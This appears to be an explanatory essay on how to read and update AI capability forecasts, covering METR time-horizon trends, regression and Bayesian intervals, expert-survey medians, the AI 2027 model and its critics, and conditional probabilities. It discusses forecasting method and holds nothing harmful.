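After a miss, a forecaster first has to check the measurement, as the six versions of the Opus 4.6 comparison show. If the measurement is sound, the pattern of later misses can help identify the cause. The table shows invented misses, in doublings above the forecast, for four successive models spaced evenly in time.

| Cause | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
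|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| A lasting jump | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Slope too low | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Wrong curve | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |

If a forecast misses because of bad luck, later results scatter around it. If its slope is too low, the miss grows steadily, and updating the slope corrects it. If the curve bends upward, the miss grows faster and faster, and any new slope will soon be too low. Unlike the regression, the random walk allows for a lasting jump.

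The last two rows differ by at most 0.4 doublings, and the scatter around the five-model line is 0.35, so four results would often be too few to tell the two rows apart.

METR's time horizon was hardest to measure for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's benchmark scores into a horizon of 87 hours. That estimate is converted from a different index, and METR considers even its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If 87 hours were accurate, it would be above the 99.7th percentile of the five-model fit, which has a median of about 9 hours for that date, and would be very hard to attribute to bad luck. A result of exactly 16 hours would be at the 91st percentile, close to where the Opus 4.6 result fell.

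Including Anthropic's unreleased models helped METR with the same problem. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Brinsa reports that the newer internal models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Infobae reports that the estimate of total acceleration was 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose to 1.9 times once METR included the unreleased models.

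A forecaster can also ask what else would have to be true if only a constant were wrong. In the filtered AI Futures runs, the typical AI in September 2026 had the research taste of a median human researcher, and she can look for evidence of that separately. METR found that AI was mostly assisting Anthropic's researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This doesn't refute the filtered runs, because an AI might have good taste and still need help with other work. But if better evidence showed that AI's taste was poor, the speed-up would have to come from something the model leaves out or represents badly.

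Testing models on unseen data is a more systematic way to compare them. Epoch AI fitted several curves to part of its data and measured how well each predicted the rest. On the three measures that had sped up, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. A steeper single line would have missed the jump between the two groups. The method works less well for the AI Futures Model, which has had only a few outcomes to predict.

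With so few outcomes, a forecaster may learn that something is wrong with her model without learning what it is. Suppose that before METR's report she had given 60% to the model being sound, 25% to a wrong constant and 15% to a wrong structure. The chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 is 4% if the model is sound, and she judges that it is 25% under either fault. By Bayes' rule, her credence in a sound model falls to 19%, while her credence in a wrong constant rises to 50% and in a wrong structure to 30%. The odds between the two faults stay at 5 to 3, because the result was equally likely under both.

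Lifland and colleagues reached a similar position. They considered changing the model's constants and changing its structure, but came to no strong conclusion about which would correct the model. Their revised forecast still uses the old structure for its filtered runs, so it doesn't yet allow for the possibility that the structure caused the miss.

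## Reading a published forecast

A published probability may be the output of a formula, a person's belief, or a belief that started from a formula. A reader needs to know which before deciding how far to trust it, because the same number can depend on very different assumptions.

### One interval with two meanings

The regression on five models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, gave a 95% prediction interval of 43 to 650 hours for the horizon of a model released in late December 2027. In classical statistics, the 95% describes how often the method succeeds. If someone repeatedly drew five models and one later model from a straight-line trend with normal scatter, and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the later model's horizon. The theory does not give a probability that the forecaster's one interval will contain the horizon.

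A Bayesian calculation does give one, but it needs a prior. The standard flat prior is

$$p(a,\,b,\,\ln\sigma)\;\propto\;1$$

where a is the height of the trend line, b is its slope and σ is the true scatter. Every height, every slope and every value of ln σ counts as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives the new model's log horizon a Student-t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, centred on the fitted line, with the same spread as in the classical formula, so the interval is again 43 to 650 hours. But the 95% is now a probability that this particular model's horizon lies in this particular range, for someone who accepts the prior and the straight line.

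Hardly anyone believes the flat prior, under which a falling horizon is no less likely than a rising one. The prior also gives twice as much weight to doubling times of 50 to 100 days as to doubling times of 100 to 200 days, because it is flat over doublings per day, and the faster range covers 0.01 to 0.02 while the slower one covers only 0.005 to 0.01.

The choice between a flat and an informed prior hardly matters with five models. Without GPT-4, the flat prior's 95% interval for the doubling time is 66 to 687 days, far wider than the informed prior's 119 to 230 days. A reader who knows something about AI progress shouldn't adopt the wider range as her own belief.

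### From a fitted probability to a credence

The same regression gives a 97.5% chance of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2028. A reader has to accept four premises to adopt that probability as her credence.

A reader who adopts a fitted distribution as her own forecast must believe that the curve will hold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives the example of a baby who doubles in weight in four months but will not keep doubling until college. The reader must also believe that future models will scatter around the line about as much as past ones, though METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that measurement error, at least, has grown. Finally, she must believe that the measure is a good stand-in for the event she cares about, and that she has no other relevant evidence, such as news of a chip shortage.

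Suppose she gives each premise a 90% chance and treats them as independent. All four then hold with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If q is the chance of a 167-hour horizon when at least one premise fails, her credence is

$$0.66\times0.975+0.34\times q$$

If q is 30%, this is 74%, and it ranges from 64% to 98% depending on q. The premise would also fail if the trend turned out to be superexponential, which would bring the date forward.

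### Whether to keep the labels

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that all probability is subjective. In his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it is not a property of the world. On his view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Her prices only have to be coherent, which means that no set of bets at those prices would make her certain to lose.

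De Finetti's work on repeated events also applies to the regression. The formula treats the models' deviations from the line as independent draws from one bell curve. The independence can rest on a forecaster's judgement, rather than on a fact about AI models. The judgement is that the order of the deviations carries no information, so she gives any sequence the same probability as the same deviations rearranged. De Finetti proved that, for a sequence that could continue forever, her beliefs then have the same form as if the deviations were independent draws from an unknown distribution. Someone who expects good years to follow good years, as Farmer and Lafond found for costs, does not make that judgement and has no reason to use the ordinary regression formula.

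The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Christian Hennig propose in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2017) that people stop using the words "objective" and "subjective". They suggest replacing "objective" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjective" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also add stability, meaning how much a conclusion changes under other reasonable choices.

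Their list is useful for judging AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project relies on guessed constants but explains many of them publicly, so it does well on transparency. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic relies partly on measurements, but outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Calling the first forecast subjective and the second objective would hide this difference in transparency.

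"Fitted" and "subjective" are still useful names for how someone produced a number, because a reader has different ways to check each kind. She can rerun a fitted distribution, look for mistakes in the code, and test the method on other data, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies. She can't rerun a person's judgement, but she can look at that person's past forecasts, examine the reasons, and ask whether the judgement already includes the trend she is about to combine it with. Choosing the regression was itself a judgement, as de Finetti would point out, but she can check the calculation that follows in ways she can't check the choice. Since most forecasts mix the two, the labels are more useful for single inputs than for whole forecasts.

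### Seven questions for a forecast

The table applies seven questions to two well-known numbers. One is METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The other is 2050, the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its LEAP panel in April and May 2026.

| Question | METR's 89 days | LEAP's 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | None; it is the rate at which the best 50% horizon has grown | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists |
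| Under what conditions? | None for the past; any extension assumes the same pace | The event happens before 2100 |
| A level or a date? | Neither | A date |
| An interval for the slope or for a future observation? | An interval around it would be for the slope | Neither; the spread of answers shows how much experts disagree |
| Which inputs are judgements? | The start date and the lengths of most of the longest tasks | All of them |
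| Which change moves the result most? | The start date: 131 days from 2023, 196 from 2019 | Probably the condition |
| Where does the late tail come from? | It has none | Partly from the 20% chance that the event doesn't happen before 2100 |

The order of these questions matters because the answers to early ones can make later ones pointless. For example, comparing the tails of two forecasts is no use if the forecasts concern different events. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about "timelines", including an AI system gaining a given capability, AI affecting the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, and human decisions no longer making a difference. The first and last could be years apart even in the same person's forecast.

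METR's 89-day doubling time is a growth rate, so a forecaster has to choose a starting point, a target and a success rate to get a date from it. If the starting point is Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in November 2025, the trend reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in February 2027 and a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, in late December 2027. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter, so requiring that rate on month-long tasks adds six to eight months and gives August or September 2027.

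None of these dates has a probability yet, because assigning one requires a prediction interval. METR's 95% interval for the starting point alone corresponds to about six months of progress at this rate.

### What the LEAP panel's 2050 implies

A person who gave both of the panel's median answers, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" turns that 40% into 50%. Her unconditional median, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance overall, is the year when her conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The two answers don't determine that year, but if the probability she assigns to AGI arriving in each year never rises after 2050, it is no later than the early 2060s.

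Because a panel has several members, multiplying its median answers to two questions may not give the same result as multiplying each expert's two answers and taking the median. The table shows two invented panels of three experts each. In both, the median chance before 2100 is 80% and the median conditional chance by 2050 is 50%.

| Panel | Expert | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
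|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| | B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| | C | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Second | D | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | E | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| | F | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The median chance of AGI by 2050 is 25% on the first panel and 48% on the second. The published medians imply that the panel's median chance can't be above 50%, because at least half the experts gave a conditional chance of 50% or less, and their unconditional chances can't be higher than that. It could still be well below 40%. The institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each expert's own answers together before taking the median.

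The wording of the event also affects the date. If AGI appears in one year and most panel members agree that it is AGI three years later, the later year counts. The 20% chance of no agreement before 2100 includes the chances of technical failure, a lasting ban, and a dispute over the definition that continues until then.

### Does a time horizon measure useful work?

One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors has listed the measure's limits on METR's website. Many of them concern how METR's tasks differ from ordinary work.

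The horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Using the same method, METR found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a screen and operating a computer. At a doubling time of 131 days, screen-based work is about two years behind software. In an earlier example from *Where's my ten minute AGI*, the best systems scored a little over 40% on simple computer tasks with a median human time of under two minutes, while people scored about 73%.

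Even within software, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs with real prices. The models' success rate had no correlation with a job's price, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. The METR researcher says he still doesn't know why.

METR's tasks also have features that probably help AI models. Each task is self-contained, so a newcomer needs no knowledge of a company's existing code. A computer scores the result, so developers can train models on very similar exercises. Task writers mostly choose problems that models can't solve yet but might solve within a year or two, which could favour the kinds of work where AI is improving fastest. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that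 they involve no other people or AI agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

That conclusion is too strong if these features affect the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. A forecaster could then allow for messiness by adding a fixed number of doublings. But even the messiest tasks were only moderately messy, and less so than original research.

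METR's November 2026 tests included work closer to that. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The results show a gap in judgement, but they come from one date, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how quickly the gap is closing.

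Reliability also matters, because some tasks are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a horizon at 99%, METR would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. The January version of its task set had 228 tasks in total. METR's 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because it comes from a curve with two fitted constants per model. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, that curve can become shallower and lower the model's 80% horizon.

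A long horizon would also be hard to interpret. Most projects that last months involve several people, but METR's tasks involve working alone. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or without any. The METR researcher says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person.

Several more steps separate completing tasks from speeding up research. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, distinguishes delegating a task from automating it, automating a task from automating a whole process, and automating a process from making faster progress. He says many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but still need software engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task. If he is right, a time-horizon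 forecast could be correct about every task on METR's list and still be wrong about when research speeds up.

The METR researcher still stands by the original long-run result, a doubling every six to seven months on software and research tasks. He does not extend this claim to the distant future, where reasonable extrapolations could lead to quite different trends.

### Naam's comparison with work at OpenAI and Google

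OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own researchers gave to AI agents. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares these rates with estimates based on benchmarks. Naam found that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

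Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch AI's index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which were 41 and 33 times the lengths he found at those companies. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

Part of this gap was predictable. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to each task, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A six-hour task on METR's scale could then take the researcher who assigned it 36 minutes. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three to four times. Naam accepts that METR and *AI 2027* had foreseen some difference, but says the observed difference is much larger.

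A constant gap only delays a forecast. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months. The gap may add no delay, because AI Futures Project chose, on METR's scale, the horizon an automated coder needs, and a forecaster who expects real work to be harder can set a higher requirement. Kokotajlo and colleagues described a change in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of that requirement from three years to one, and both figures are far longer than most coding jobs.

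Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length in March and October. METR's success curve has two constants, so two success rates are just enough to calculate them. The lower half of the table uses this method, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges.

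| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50% success doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the length at 80% success grew by only about 30% in seven months. The growth rates differ because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower.

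The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve down from tasks of two hours or more. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. The calculation can't confirm Naam's growth rate, but it shows how his result and a fast trend could both be right. The 80% figure matters more to a reader interested in AI that works without supervision.

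OpenAI warns that part of the improvement in the company data may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned to avoid hopeless requests, which would exaggerate progress, or become more ambitious, which would hide it. Success also varies by task. According to Infobae, agents working on their own completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for running models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore change the average success rate even if the AI stayed the same.

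In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had cited exponential growth on several benchmarks as evidence for short timelines. The comparison supports doubts about dates read straight off METR's chart. It has less force against the August version of the AI Futures Model, because Lifland and colleagues had already said it was unclear which time horizon an automated coder needs, and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers. That measure depends on reports from company staff, so it avoids the difference between benchmarks and real work but adds the risk that staff overestimate the benefit.

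### What "no deliberate slowdown" excludes

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This conditional forecast excludes futures in which companies agree to pause, governments restrict training, or countries sign a treaty limiting it.

The forecast still covers slowdowns that nobody intends, such as those caused by a shortage of chips or electricity, a training method that stops working, or a collapse in investment. Investment may be especially important. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If investors lost interest, progress could slow without anyone deciding to slow it, and that would count as a miss for the forecast.

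Some cases are unclear. A company that stops one training run for two weeks after an accident has acted deliberately, but few people would call the delay substantial. An export ban on chips is deliberate, but its purpose may be to slow one country rather than AI as a whole.

To get the overall probability that the event will happen in 2027, a reader has to include her own estimate of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the event has a 60% chance of happening in 2027 without a slowdown, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance and would always delay the event past 2027. If a slowdown is unrelated to whether the event would otherwise happen in 2027, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

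They are probably related, though, because rapid progress gives governments and companies more reason to act. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the futures where the researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, and 15% in the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of arrival in 2027 falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If their warning helped bring about such a pause, the event would not occur in 2027, and nobody could score the forecast.

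The condition also makes it harder to compare forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says separately that collective action to limit progress would make timelines longer. His disagreement with AI Futures Project could be partly about the technology and partly about the chance of a slowdown. Forecasters can prevent this confusion by publishing both conditional and unconditional probabilities.

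### Acting on a model that nobody has validated

In his critique of *AI 2027*, the physicist titotal objected to the choice of curve and also argued that a model needs either a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching data before anyone uses it to make important decisions. He thought this one had neither. He declined to offer his own dates because he expected precise forecasts to make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when events took a stranger course. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and warned against actions that would do great damage if the forecast were badly wrong.

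AI Futures Project replies that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school would pay a lot now for benefits spread over a whole career. If she ignores AGI because it is speculative, she is in effect assuming it is far away. Eli Lifland argues that she would do better to state a probability. She might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving while she is a student and decide that is low enough to go ahead. He bases his own decisions mainly on explicit models and his adjustments to them, because he has found recent models much better than his earlier, more intuitive guesses.

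AI 2027 also compares its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan. Armies learn from these games without expecting them to predict the war. The comparison supports publishing a scenario more than it supports the probabilities, because a war game can be useful without assigning probabilities.

Whether a weak model is good enough depends on the decision. Let C be the cost of preparing for early AGI if it comes late, and L the loss from failing to prepare if it comes early. Preparing is worthwhile on average when the probability p of early AGI satisfies

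$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

The threshold is 10% if being unprepared would be nine times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, and 40% if it would be only one and a half times as bad.

The corrections to the *AI 2027* model lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. A reader who would prepare at any probability above 10% would have prepared in either case. A reader who would prepare only above 40% would have prepared before the corrections but not after them. AI Futures Project's defence therefore works well for precautions that take little effort, while titotal's warning applies to major commitments that make sense only if the probability is high.

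The authors call large corrections normal in a young field. Kokotajlo mentions an OpenAI employee's forecast with a median estimate that running transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computation than running GPT-4, which Kokotajlo thought was far off. Correcting a parameter in a model by Tom Davidson also moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. These examples show that people correct public models, whereas they rarely correct private intuitions. They also support titotal, because a reader who expects errors of a decade should widen the next published distribution before using it.

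Lifland points out that advice to plan for extreme uncertainty doesn't settle the matter either. Extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next 1,000 years, which makes the chance within ten years 1%, below either threshold above. It could also mean giving some weight to AI company executives who expect AGI soon, in which case the chance might be well over 10%. Both sides favour robust plans, but people still need at least a rough probability to decide which futures their plans must cover.

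Some decisions allow a compromise between short and long timelines. A student can choose a course that would be useful whether AGI arrives soon or late, or save more money in case her job disappears. A compromise doesn't work when the two timelines call for conflicting plans. A campaigner who expects AGI within three years may need to work with the present government, while one who expects it in 30 may do better to spend several years gaining expertise. Doing some of each could be worse than following either plan fully.

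Zvi Mowshowitz rejects any plan that fails if superintelligence arrives in 2027. He also rejects any plan that depends on that date and has no fallback if progress takes longer.
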